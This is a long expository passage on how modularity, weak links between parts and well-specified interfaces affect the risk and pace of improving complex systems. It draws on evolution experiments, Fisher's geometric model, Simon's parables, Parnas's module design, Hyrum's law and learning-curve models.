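Organisms allow a more direct test of the Optimization Paradox, because biologists can compare the same lineage before and after it adapts. In one experiment, twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* have evolved in the same glucose-limited broth for decades. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) compared the ancestors with descendants from 50,000 generations later, whose fitness was more than 70% higher. They inserted pieces of DNA at over 100,000 places in the bacteria's genomes, each piece usually disabling the gene it landed in. Then they let the mutants compete and used DNA sequencing to track which became more common.

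Most insertions changed fitness by no more than 2 or 3%. Among the rest, harmful ones far outnumbered helpful ones. The share of insertions that raised fitness by more than 3% fell from 0.9% in the ancestors to 0.5% in the descendants. The distribution of harmful effects hardly changed, and the average effect showed no consistent trend.

This supports the paradox, but less dramatically than its name suggests. Helpful mutations were so rare in the ancestor that losing almost half of them couldn't noticeably raise the share of harmful ones. A random change was about as dangerous to the ancestor as to its descendants, but a helpful one took nearly twice as many attempts to find in the descendants. The experiment mostly measured what happens when a gene stops working, so milder mutations might follow a different pattern. The results also leave out two of the twelve evolved strains because their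 measurements were unreliable.

The contrast is greater when one of the organisms is in poor condition. *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations* (Silander, Tenaillon and Chao, 2007) compared well-adapted populations of a virus that infects bacteria with populations that had accumulated harmful mutations. It estimated that 16% of new mutations were helpful in the low-fitness populations and none in the high-fitness ones. The zero means only that helpful mutations were too rare to detect with 50 parents and 50 offspring measured per population. The typical size of an effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the main difference was in how often mutations helped, as we would expect from Fisher's model.

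### What neutral changes make possible

A neutral change was a wasted move in the dial machine, but it can be useful later in a system whose parts interact, because it puts different versions of the system one change away. When no single change would improve the system, a search can keep making neutral changes until an improvement is one step away.

Schulte and colleagues repeatedly made neutral changes to a sorting program of fewer than 200 low-level instructions. After 250 changes, the variants still passed all the tests and had become more tolerant of further random changes, partly because they had accumulated useless instructions. When the researchers prevented the program from growing, its tolerance still rose slightly.

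They also tested whether neutral variants could fix bugs by accident. They planted five bugs in each of eleven programs, then made 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using any test that could detect the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed a bug. Altogether the variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, and about 1 variant in 270 fixed at least one. Most of these repairs left the faulty code alone and changed something elsewhere that kept the bug from showing. Links between parts can therefore spread accidental benefits as well as harm. They didn't check whether the same variants introduced new bugs, so the experiment doesn't show that a typical neutral variant was better than the original.

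### Changes with some guidance

All these odds are for changes made blindly, and even slight foresight improves them enormously. Fisher's condition for improvement, cos *θ* > *r*/(2*z*), doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, *n*. With *z* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, a change is an improvement if its direction is within about 87 degrees of the right one. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost never that close, but someone who knows even roughly which way to go can easily choose one that is.

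The same geometry shows how much unforeseen harm a planned change can do and still help overall. Suppose a system is at distance *z* from its ideal, and an engineer's change moves it 0.1 closer in the intended direction but also disturbs many other traits at random. In many dimensions, the combined disturbance is almost at right angles to the intended direction, so if its size is *s*, Pythagoras' theorem gives a new squared distance of about (*z* − 0.1)² + *s*². Starting from *z* = 1, the change still helps as long as *s* is below about 0.44, more than four times the intended gain. At *z* = 0.5 the limit is 0.3, and at *z* = 0.2 it is about 0.17. Planned changes therefore face the Optimization Paradox too, but in a milder form.

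Smaller steps also help when foresight is poor. With 10,000 traits and *z* = 1, cutting *r* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of improvement from 1 in 3.5 million to 31%. But each success then gains very little, and even a slightly noisy test may fail to distinguish it from a failure.

Without foresight or smaller steps, a system has to rely on testing. With 1,000 traits, finding one improvement takes about 18 random changes of size 0.1 at *z* = 1 and about 1,300 at *z* = 0.5. These figures assume that the test measures all 1,000 traits. If it measures only 50, changes that improve those 50 but make the other 950 worse will pass.

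## How weak links between parts confine the damage

Even if a test catches a harmful change, someone may have to redo the work that the failure destroyed. How much they have to redo depends on how the system fits together. Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and their customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora fits ten parts together into a subassembly that holds together on its own, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and finally joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

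### How much faster Hora works

Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row without a call, which happens in about 43 attempts per million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but about 90% of his attempts at each one succeed.

Simon estimated the difference in speed by multiplying three ratios. Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete. Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, 100 parts against 5, and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 20 × 20,000 / 111 times as long, which he rounded to 4,000.

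The right answer is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course, credits Nancy Lynch with spotting the error and Tom Leighton with the correct analysis. Let *q* = 0.99 be the chance that a step goes uninterrupted, and let *S*ₖ be the average number of steps needed to get *k* parts together. The watchmaker first has to get *k* − 1 parts together and then take one more step, which fails with probability 1 − *q* and sends him back to the beginning. So *S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*S*ₖ, which gives *S*ₖ = (*S*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*q*. Starting from *S*₀ = 0, an unbroken run of *n* parts takes

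*S*ₙ = 1/*q* + 1/*q*² + … + 1/*q*ⁿ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *q*)

steps on average. For Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, this is about 2,316,000. For Hora, it is 10.57 steps for each of 111 assemblies, or about 1,174. The ratio is about 1,970.

Simon mistakenly counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts. That figure is right for attempts that a call interrupts, but nine out of ten attempts finish and take ten steps.

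The ratio also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call falls to 1 in 1,000, Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus. If it falls below about 1 in 5,000, Tempus is faster, because Hora takes 110 extra steps to join his subassemblies.

The parable depends above all on the subassemblies being stable, meaning that each group of ten parts holds together without the other 990. Dividing the watch into groups of ten on paper would not help Tempus if each group still fell apart when he let go of it. Simon also assumed that the chance of losing an assembly at each step stays the same as the assembly grows. He admitted that this was unrealistic but thought it understated Hora's advantage, since a large loose assembly is probably more likely to come apart than a small one.

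Simon meant the parable to apply to evolution, which has no designer. Molecules drift together by chance and drift apart again unless they form something stable. Complex things can then arise quickly only by building on stable intermediate forms. Simon inferred that most of the complex things we find should be hierarchies, because those "are the ones that have the time to evolve." As Saltzer points out, this is a claim about which systems survive, and it doesn't follow that a designer should begin by drawing a hierarchy.

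The story of Tempus and Hora is about building watches, while Minsky's concern was changing a machine that already works. Egidi and Marengo connect the two problems in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*. A system that adapts has to keep working even though many of its changes fail, and this is easier if each failure stays inside one part.

### A safe with clicking dials

Hora can see whether his ten parts hold together, and someone looking for a better design needs a similar sign that a part is right. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries the 100¹⁰ combinations blindly can expect to go through half of them, or fifty billion billion, before the door opens. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

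Both safes have the same dials and combination, and on both the burglar can turn one dial without moving the others. The only difference is that the defective safe lets the burglar test each dial separately. Dividing a system into parts therefore does little to help a search unless someone can also test the parts separately.

The number of tries rises steeply with the size of the smallest group that one can test. Suppose each pair of dials clicks only when both are right. Each pair has 10,000 settings, so the five pairs take about 25,000 tries on average. If the dials click only in two groups of five, the search takes about ten billion.

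Simon didn't know whether the watchmakers or the safe made a better model of evolution. He thought the savings were too small in the watchmaker model because the parts always come together in the right order. They might be too large in the safe model, where every arrangement is equally likely.

The click is also unusually trustworthy, since a dial that clicks will still be right when the burglar tries the door. Engineers rarely have such a reliable test for a single part. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2003), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, quote an account of how Intel designed its Itanium processor. Separate groups each worked on one piece of the chip without knowing exactly how the pieces would fit together. When the team first put the modules together on a plan, in 1996, the modules took up far more space than Intel could afford to manufacture. Later, engineers made slight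 design changes to speed up slow signals. Many of these changes upset the timing elsewhere, so a change to one module could make work for several hundred people. The modules shared the chip's area and its timing, and no group could check either by testing its own module alone.

### Heat in a divided building

Most modules share something, so Simon needed a theory for systems whose parts are only almost separate. He explained this property, near-decomposability, with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the whole building it takes days.

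Simon described the building with a matrix, in which each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference. The matrix is nearly decomposable if all the entries linking different rooms are below some small number, *ε*. A building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each is enough to show what follows. Suppose a cubicle's temperature moves towards its neighbour's in the same room by 1 degree per hour for each degree of difference, but only by 0.01 towards that of the cubicle behind the wall:

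| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The difference between two cubicles in the same room then halves about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the rooms' averages halves about every 35 hours. From one set of starting temperatures, the building cools and warms like this:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
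|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 100 hours | 20.7 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Simon summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions: in the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Here, the average temperature of room A depends on the average of room B, and it makes no difference whether B's cubicles start at 18 and 12 degrees or both at 15. After the first few hours, we need only one thermometer per room.

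The first proposition means that weak links give someone changing a system time to correct a mistake before its effects spread far. If a burst of heat enters A1, it spreads to A2 within an hour or two, but only about 7% of it has reached room B after eight hours. If someone notices the heat and removes it quickly, room B will hardly be affected. Otherwise, the heat will eventually warm the whole building.

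Heat also weakens as it spreads, unlike some kinds of damage. At Cloudflare, when a single rule produced no results, the code that collected results failed completely and almost at once. Egidi and Marengo distinguish three meanings of "strong interaction": one part's behaviour depends closely on another's, effects travel quickly between parts, or many pairs of parts interact. The link between the rule and the collecting code was strong in the first two senses.

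Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems make up a tiny share of all imaginable systems, yet he found them throughout nature and society. He recognised an exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries. He also admitted that they might seem common partly because complex systems without a hierarchy could be too hard for us to understand or even notice.

### The twelve parts again

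The twelve-part system gives a rough idea of how much harm the missing links prevent. Suppose that a change to one part breaks each part that directly depends on it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. In the fully linked version, the change leaves all eleven other parts working with probability 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. In the modular version, only three parts directly depend on B2, so the probability for a change to B2 is 0.9³, or 0.73. For B4, which C1 also depends on, it is 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

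This advantage is modest if an engineer can detect and undo every harmful change. It takes about 1.4 attempts to make a harmless change to B2 in the modular version and 3.2 in the fully linked one. But if ten such changes have to be made together, the chance that all of them are harmless is about 1 in 24 in the modular version and 1 in 108,000 in the fully linked one. Tempus has the same difficulty, since he needs a long run without a failure and can't save his progress.

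The gap widens if each broken part can in turn break the parts that depend on it, again with probability 0.1 each. In the modular version, a change to B2 breaks 0.37 other parts on average, and the damage spreads beyond module B only about once in 84 changes. In the fully linked version, a change breaks 3.1 other parts on average, and in about a quarter of cases it breaks at least six of the eleven.

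A system can have many links between its modules and still be fairly safe, as long as the links are weak. If B2 could also break each of the eight parts outside its module, but only with probability 0.01, the chance of a harmless change would fall only from 0.73 to 0.67. But the risk from weak links adds up. In a system of 1,000 parts with modules of four, B2 would have 996 such links, and only about 1 change in 30,000 would be harmless. As a system grows, each part therefore needs fewer or weaker links to other modules to keep changes safe.

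These calculations assume that parts break independently and that rearranging them makes none of them more fragile. They also count only harm and leave out the helpful changes that a system needs.

### Does confinement make improvement faster?

In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) argued that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under mutation and natural selection. He offered this as an explanation for why all many-celled organisms seem to be nearly decomposable. Fisher's geometric model is a good way to test this argument because it covers both helpful and harmful changes.

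A random change of size *r* to all *n* traits of an organism at distance *z* from its ideal helps with probability of about 1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*z*). Now suppose that each change affects only *k* of the traits, and that the organism's shortfall is spread evenly over all *n*. The *k* traits then account for a share *k*/*n* of the squared distance, so the distance that matters to the change is *z*√(*k*/*n*). Putting this into the formula, with *k* traits in place of *n*, gives

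*r*√*k* / (2*z*√(*k*/*n*)) = *r*√*n*/2*z*,

which is what we had before. The odds don't improve at all. A confined change disturbs fewer traits, but there is also less to put right among them.

This assumes that the total size of a change stays the same however few traits it affects. If the size per trait stays the same instead, the total size falls to *r*√(*k*/*n*), and the quantity inside Φ is multiplied by √(*k*/*n*). With 1,000 traits, *z* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, confining each change to 100 traits raises the chance of improvement from 6% to 31%. The chance rises because the change is smaller in total, and a change of the same reduced size spread over all 1,000 traits would also have a 31% chance. Smaller changes also gain less when they succeed.

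Modularity looks better when the problem is confined to one module. Suppose an organism has 100 modules of ten traits each, and the entire shortfall lies in one of them. A change of size 0.1 to the faulty module helps 44% of the time, while a change to any other module does harm. If changes fall on modules at random, only 0.44% of them help, compared with 6% of changes that disturb every trait. But each helpful change gains so much more that the modular organism still makes about 40% more progress per change tried. In a living population the advantage is larger, because mutations with small benefits usually disappear by chance. An engineer who can tell which module is faulty gains the most, because 44% of random changes to that module help.

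Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the cost of complexity*, used Fisher's model of a population in which at most one mutation spreads at a time. They let each mutation affect only a subset of the traits, to test whether this removed the cost of complexity that Orr had found. Restricting mutations in this way helped most when only a few traits were far from their ideal. But the rate of adaptation still fell at least in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of traits, so an organism with twice as many traits would adapt at most half as fast. Welch and Waxman concluded that changes like this to the model ease the cost only "to a limited extent".

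They also found that modularity can slow adaptation. This could happen, for example, if the shortfall is spread evenly over 1,000 traits and *z* = 1. Each trait is then only about 0.03 from its ideal, so a step of 0.1 in a single trait always overshoots and leaves the organism worse off. The same step spread over all the traits would help 6% of the time.

The cost of complexity in real organisms depends on how the total size of a mutation grows with the number of traits it affects. Zhang (2023) reviews measurements of this relationship in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*. If the total size is proportional to *n*ᵇ, where *n* now counts the affected traits, then *b* = 0 means a fixed total size, as Orr assumed, and *b* = 0.5 means a fixed size per trait. Estimates of *b* are about 0.60 for the shape of yeast cells and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis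 thaliana*. At values like these, the cost of complexity is much smaller than Orr calculated, and adaptation is fastest when a mutation affects an intermediate number of traits. The estimates are uncertain because biologists can measure only a small fraction of an organism's traits and often miss small effects.

Modularity also influences which traits improve first. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026) compared two versions of Fisher's model with two traits. When nearly every mutation affected both traits, the population took the steepest route towards the ideal, and the trait under stronger selection kept increasing its lead. When each mutation affected only one trait, the population did not follow that route. If many helpful mutations were competing to spread, those with the largest benefits crowded out the rest, so one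 trait could stop improving even though helpful mutations for it were available. As the leading trait improved, its remaining helpful mutations became rarer and less beneficial, and the other trait began to catch up until the ratio between the two stabilised.

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the long-running *E. coli* experiment. The effective number of genes in which mutations were spreading rose from about 55 at the start to about 85 by generation 17,500, then levelled off. They expected this if selection first improved mainly a few lagging modules and later improved many at once. However, their data covered only which genes mutated, not how well each function worked.

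## How an interface lets one part change without the others

Weak links between modules make a change to one less likely to harm the others, but an engineer who knows only that the links are weak still has to guess which changes are safe. A good interface removes much of the guessing by specifying what other modules can rely on. Any change that preserves those guarantees is safe for modules that rely on nothing else. How freely an engineer can change a module depends on what the interface guarantees and where the designer draws the boundaries between modules.

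### Two ways to divide an index program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a program that makes a keyword index. The program reads lines of text, such as book titles. It makes further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also produces "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". Then it prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title by looking up any of its words.

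Parnas thought that most programmers would divide this program by its processing steps. One module reads the lines into memory, one makes the shifted versions, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. To save space, the input module packs four characters into each memory cell. The other modules read those cells directly, so the programmers writing them have to know about the packing.

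Parnas's own design uses information hiding, which means starting from the decisions that are likely to change and hiding each in a module. He added a sixth module to store the lines, and only that module's author needs to know how they are stored. The other modules get characters from it by position. For example, CHAR(3, 2, 1) returns the first character of the second word of the third line.

Suppose the engineers later decide to store one character per cell, which takes more space but is faster to read. In the design based on steps, the input module has to write the new format, the shifting module has to find where words start in it, and the sorting and printing modules have to fetch characters differently. Parnas counted all five modules as affected, although the module that runs the others might need little work. In the design based on hidden decisions, the engineers rewrite only the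 storage module. CHAR(3, 2, 1) still returns the same character, so the other five modules can stay as they are.

Parnas went through five likely changes in this way. The numbers of modules affected are:

| Decision that changes | Divided by steps | Divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into a cell | 5 | 1 |
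| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting everything before printing starts | at least 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column looks so good partly because Parnas designed the modules with these changes in mind. A change he hadn't planned for could spread further. If customers wanted some words in italics, the storage module would have to hold more than plain characters, so its interface would change, and so would the input, shifting and printing modules. Information hiding therefore depends on predicting which decisions will change. A good programmer could also write the whole program in a week or two, so the example can't show how much work the method saves on a large one.

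Parnas pointed out that both designs could produce identical running programs. If every request for a character required a separate call to the storage module, the program would be slow, so he suggested using a tool to copy that module's instructions into the places that needed them. The finished program might then have no clear boundary between the modules, but the programmers would still have one to work with. Information hiding reduces how much the programmer writing one module has to know about the others.

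He also found a mistake in his own design. The shifting module's interface specified a fixed order for its lines, which the other modules didn't need. Without that requirement, engineers could have rewritten the module to produce the lines in alphabetical order, leaving the sorting module with almost nothing to do. Every requirement on a module rules out some future changes to it, so an interface should specify only what its users need.

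### What an interface has to promise

An interface must specify what a module's operations do, as well as their names and the form of their inputs and outputs. Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, compare a stack, which returns the item that arrived last, with a queue, which returns the item that arrived first. Both might have operations called "put" and "get" that take and return the same kinds of data. An automatic check of the form would accept either, but a program written for a stack is unlikely to work with a queue.

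A full interface therefore also covers what each operation does and what happens when something goes wrong. In Parnas's design, if another module makes an invalid request, the storage module passes control to an error routine that the storage module's users must supply.

Guarantees about time and resources matter too. The C++ standard requires that sorting *n* items take at most a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n*. According to LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, a design document for a widely used C++ library, version 13 of that library could take a number proportional to *n*². For a million items, that is roughly a trillion comparisons instead of 20 million. The answer would be correct, but the program might seem to have frozen. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 involved a database query that was not required to limit its results to the number of entries the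 module using them could handle.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared an interface to a contract with a courier. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kilograms and measures at most 2 metres in any direction. The courier must then deliver it across Paris within four hours. The customer's side is the *precondition*, which must hold before the work starts, and the courier's side is the *postcondition*, which must hold afterwards. The courier owes nothing if the package is too heavy, but is at fault if a package that meets the conditions arrives late. Meyer also ruled out hidden clauses, so the courier can't refuse a package for a reason that isn't in the contract.

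The contract also determines which replacements are safe. A new courier who accepts 10 kilograms or delivers in two hours can take over without causing problems for any customer, but one who accepts only 3 kilograms or takes six hours can't. A replacement may demand less or deliver more, but it must not demand more or deliver less. This is called *substitutability*. Liskov and Wing defined it more strictly, requiring that any property provable about the original from its specification also hold for the replacement.

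An interface that specifies less allows more replacements. Liskov and Wing describe a "bag", which may return any of the items it holds. A stack always returns the latest item added, which a bag is allowed to do, so a stack can replace a bag. But a bag can't replace a stack, because the program may need the latest item.

### Testing at the boundary

Engineers can test whether a new version of a module still does everything its interface specifies by calling it as its users would and checking the results. If it does, and its users rely on nothing else, the change has done no harm elsewhere, so engineers need to check only that module. In the modular version of the twelve-part system, an engineer who changes part B2 has to check that module B still works and that B4 still provides what its interface with C1 specifies, but doesn't have to look inside modules A and C. Passing these tests is somewhat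 like hearing a click from Simon's defective safe, but less reliable, because tests try only some of the possible inputs.

*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that, without running the program, tools can detect changes of form quite accurately but can't reliably detect changes of behaviour. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives the example of a chat plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. The plugin asked lodash, a library of ready-made JavaScript functions, for three random items from a list. In a later version of lodash, the same function ignored the number and returned a single item. JavaScript doesn't check how many inputs a function receives, so the call still ran. The plugin ended up with an empty list of venues and failed six of its tests, but the error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

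These tests detected the harm but not its source. Meyer's method makes the source easier to find, because the program can check the contract's conditions as it runs. A broken precondition points to a mistake in the caller, and a broken postcondition points to a mistake in the module. If the new lodash function had rejected the extra number, the error would have appeared at the call that needed changing.

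### One stable interface in the middle

One interface can serve many modules on each side. If 20 applications have to work over 10 kinds of network, and each combination needs its own connecting software, programmers have to write 200 pieces. With one common interface, they need only 30, one for each application and one for each kind of network.

The Internet works this way. Georgia Tech lists six layers, from applications such as Firefox at the top to physical connections such as DSL, which carries data over telephone lines, at the bottom. There are many alternatives near the top and bottom, but only one at the network layer, the Internet Protocol (IP). Engineers call this structure an hourglass, with IP as its narrow waist. They can invent a new video service without knowing what cables will carry it, or run decades-old services over a new kind of cable.

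IP guarantees very little. Systems Approach's *Narrow Waists and Big Ideas* explains that it solved only the problem of addressing and routing data across the world, and left reliability, security and mobility to others. The packets of data it carries may disappear or arrive in the wrong order. TCP, a protocol in the layer above, resends missing packets and restores the order.

Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, explained why such weak promises can be useful. One specification is weaker than another if all its promises follow from the other's. Any network that meets the stronger specification also meets the weaker one, so the weaker one has at least as many possible implementations. But any application that works with the weaker specification also works with the stronger one, so the weaker one supports at most as many applications. For example, software above IP can add reliability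 by resending packets, but it can't guarantee that a packet will arrive within a hundredth of a second if the network below guarantees nothing about timing.

Beck's solution is to decide which applications are necessary and then choose the weakest interface that supports them all. His theorem doesn't help with choosing the applications, which may be the hardest part. It also counts what people could build, whether or not they build it.

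According to Systems Approach, each generation of mobile phone networks tied its overall design to a particular technology, so the design had to change whenever the technology did. The Internet has avoided this, but so much depends on its waist that the waist itself has become hard to change. The computer scientists Akhshabi and Dovrolis, who modelled how the hourglass forms, call the protocols there "ossified".

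### Relying on what nobody promised

Everything so far assumes that users rely only on the promises. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that if a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of what was promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. "All" is an exaggeration for a module with few users, but it becomes more plausible as their number grows. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of relying on some unpromised behaviour, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of ten users relies on it. With 10,000 users, it is almost certain that at least one does.

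Sorting is a well-documented case. If a C++ program sorts people by surname, the standard doesn't specify which of two Smiths should come first. But a given version of the library may always put them in the same order, and programs come to depend on it. LLVM's engineers wanted to introduce faster sorting methods, but Google found a couple of thousand tests that depended on such details. Some of the trouble came from "golden" tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. As *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) explains, such a test can detect that the output has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Re-sorting imports* describes golden tests causing trouble even when Google engineers reordered the lists of outside code that Java files use, one of the safest changes a programmer can make.

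When one part relies on behavior that another part's interface does not promise, it adds a mark to the dependency matrix in a cell that the designers had left blank. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes that some programs even depend on a bug and break when someone fixes it.

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* compares three remedies for a similar problem with hash tables, a common way to store data for quick retrieval. Java's documentation warns that the order in which a hash table lists its contents may change. In practice the order stays the same for years, so people rely on it. A company can ask every team to correct its code, but new dependencies will form before the next upgrade. The designers can promise the existing behaviour, as the makers of the testing tool JUnit did with the order of its tests, but then they can't change it. Google chose to make the order random,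 so that nobody could depend on it. LLVM's library has a similar option, which shuffles items before sorting them. It is off by default because it slows programs down and can make their results hard to reproduce.

Random variation works only for behaviour that nobody needs to stay the same. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) points out that debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, need stable output. Users can also come to rely on the randomness itself. Google's guide to software engineering reports that some code uses the random order of hash tables as an inefficient source of random numbers, so making the order predictable again would break that code.

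### Details that leak through

Hidden details can also affect users who rely only on the interface. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that this happens to some degree with every non-trivial *abstraction* (a simplified view of something more complicated). TCP makes an unreliable network look reliable, but it can't deliver anything if the cable is cut. If the network is overloaded, everything still arrives, but slowly.

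Another of Spolsky's examples is software that lets programs use files on a distant machine as if they were local. Some users kept their email-forwarding instructions in such files. When the distant machine failed, the mail system couldn't find the instructions, so it didn't forward the messages, and a few were lost.

Surfing Complexity's *Abstractions and implicit preconditions* (2020) describes the underlying problem as a precondition that the user may not know about. Designers can partly address this by stating the precondition and defining an error for when it fails. If the mail system could distinguish "there is no such file" from "the machine isn't answering", it could keep the message and try again later. But designers can state only the conditions they have thought of, and users must handle every new error.

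Users can also learn how the hidden part works, which Spolsky thought they would eventually have to do. He concluded that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning. People who know how the hidden part works are tempted to rely on details that nobody promised. For example, Spolsky mentions databases that answer a query much faster if it requires *a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *a* = *c* than if it requires only the first two, even though the third follows from them. A programmer who adds the redundant condition gets a faster answer but depends on how the current version of the database works.

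### Resources that modules share

Two modules can do everything their interfaces specify and still interfere with each other through something they both use. Meyer's example is a queue with limited space, to which several programs add items. The precondition for adding an item is that the queue isn't full. Even if a program checks this first, another may take the last space between the check and the addition. Programmers usually prevent this by combining the check and the addition into a single step that no other program can interrupt. The check is then reliable, but other programs may have to wait, and the queue can still fill up.

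Memory, processor time and network capacity cause similar trouble and are often left out of interfaces. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 spread after Teams traffic moved onto servers that also carried email. The groups designing Intel's Itanium chip had to share its area. One remedy is to give each module a fixed share of the resource and state that share in the interface. Engineers can then test each module alone to see whether it stays within its share.

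Fixed shares can be wasteful, however. Suppose two modules each normally use 4 gigabytes of memory but occasionally need 10. A machine with 14 gigabytes can serve both as long as they don't peak at the same time, but fixed shares large enough for both peaks would require 20. Engineers also have to know that the modules share a resource before they can divide it, and they may not find out until it runs short.

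## How the links between parts set the pace of improvement

Interfaces and weak links make each change safer, but they don't necessarily make a system improve faster. For manufactured goods, we can measure the pace of improvement by how quickly costs fall. T. P. Wright studied the cost of building aircraft this way in 1936, and researchers have since done the same for solar cells, transistors, coal plants and many other products. They often find a power law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed that this percentage depends on how many links a product's parts have.

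### Redrawing costs at random

In their model, a product consists of *n* parts, or a manufacturing process of *n* steps, and each has a cost. For example, a factory might move boxes across a room with a forklift and later replace it with a conveyor belt. Each attempt at improvement goes like this:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Use the dependency matrix to find every part whose cost depends on it, including the part itself.
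3. Draw a new cost at random for each of these parts.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep all of them. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

Let *d* be the number of costs that an attempt redraws. If the parts have no links, *d* = 1. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a part costs *c*, the chance that a new draw is lower is *c*, and a lower draw averages *c*/2. Each success therefore halves the cost on average, but at half the cost, the next success takes twice as long on average. For a single part, the average cost after *t* attempts is exactly 1/(1 + *t*). It takes 9 attempts to bring the cost down to 0.1, 19 to reach 0.05 and 39 to reach 0.025. So returns diminish even when the parts have no links.

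Links between parts make improvements become rarer much faster as cost falls. An attempt that redraws *d* costs succeeds only if the new costs add up to less than the old total, *C*. If *C* is at most 1, the chance of this is *C*ᵈ/*d*!. With *d* = 5, the chance is 1 in 120 when *C* = 1, but only 1 in 3,840 when *C* = 0.5. Halving the cost therefore makes success 32 times rarer, compared with only twice as rare for a single part.

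When every part has the same *d*, McNerney and colleagues show that the average cost eventually falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/(*γd*)).

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The chance that a random new version of a part costs less than *c* is proportional to *c*^*γ* when *c* is small, so *γ* = 1 in the examples above. Halving the cost takes 2^(*γd*) times as many attempts in total. With *γ* = 1, this gives:

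| Costs redrawn per attempt (*d*) | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Total attempts needed to cut it to a tenth | Cost after attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 79% |
| 5 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 87% |
| 12 | 4,096 times | a trillion times | 94% |

The number of parts, *n*, doesn't appear in the exponent. A product with a thousand parts takes longer to start improving, because each part receives a smaller share of the attempts, but its cost then follows the same power law as that of a small product with the same *d*. Extra parts therefore do little harm unless they bring extra links, whereas in Orr's cost of complexity, extra traits slowed adaptation because each mutation disturbed all of them.

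### Bottlenecks

In real products, some parts have many more links than others. A part's cost can fall when someone changes that part or another part it depends on. In the long run, the part improves mainly through whichever of these changes redraws the fewest costs. The *design complexity*, *d*\*, is the largest of these minimum numbers across all parts. It replaces *d* in the exponent because the slowest part eventually accounts for most of the remaining cost.

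In the fully linked version of the twelve-part system, every change redraws twelve costs, so *d*\* = 12. In the modular version, a change to A4, B4 or C4 redraws five costs because another module relies on each of them, and any other change redraws four. But A4 can also become cheaper through a change to A1, which redraws only four. The same is true of B4 and C4 in their modules, so *d*\* = 4 and the three links between modules don't affect the long-run rate. Halving the cost therefore takes 16 times as many attempts in the modular version and 4,096 times in the fully linked one.

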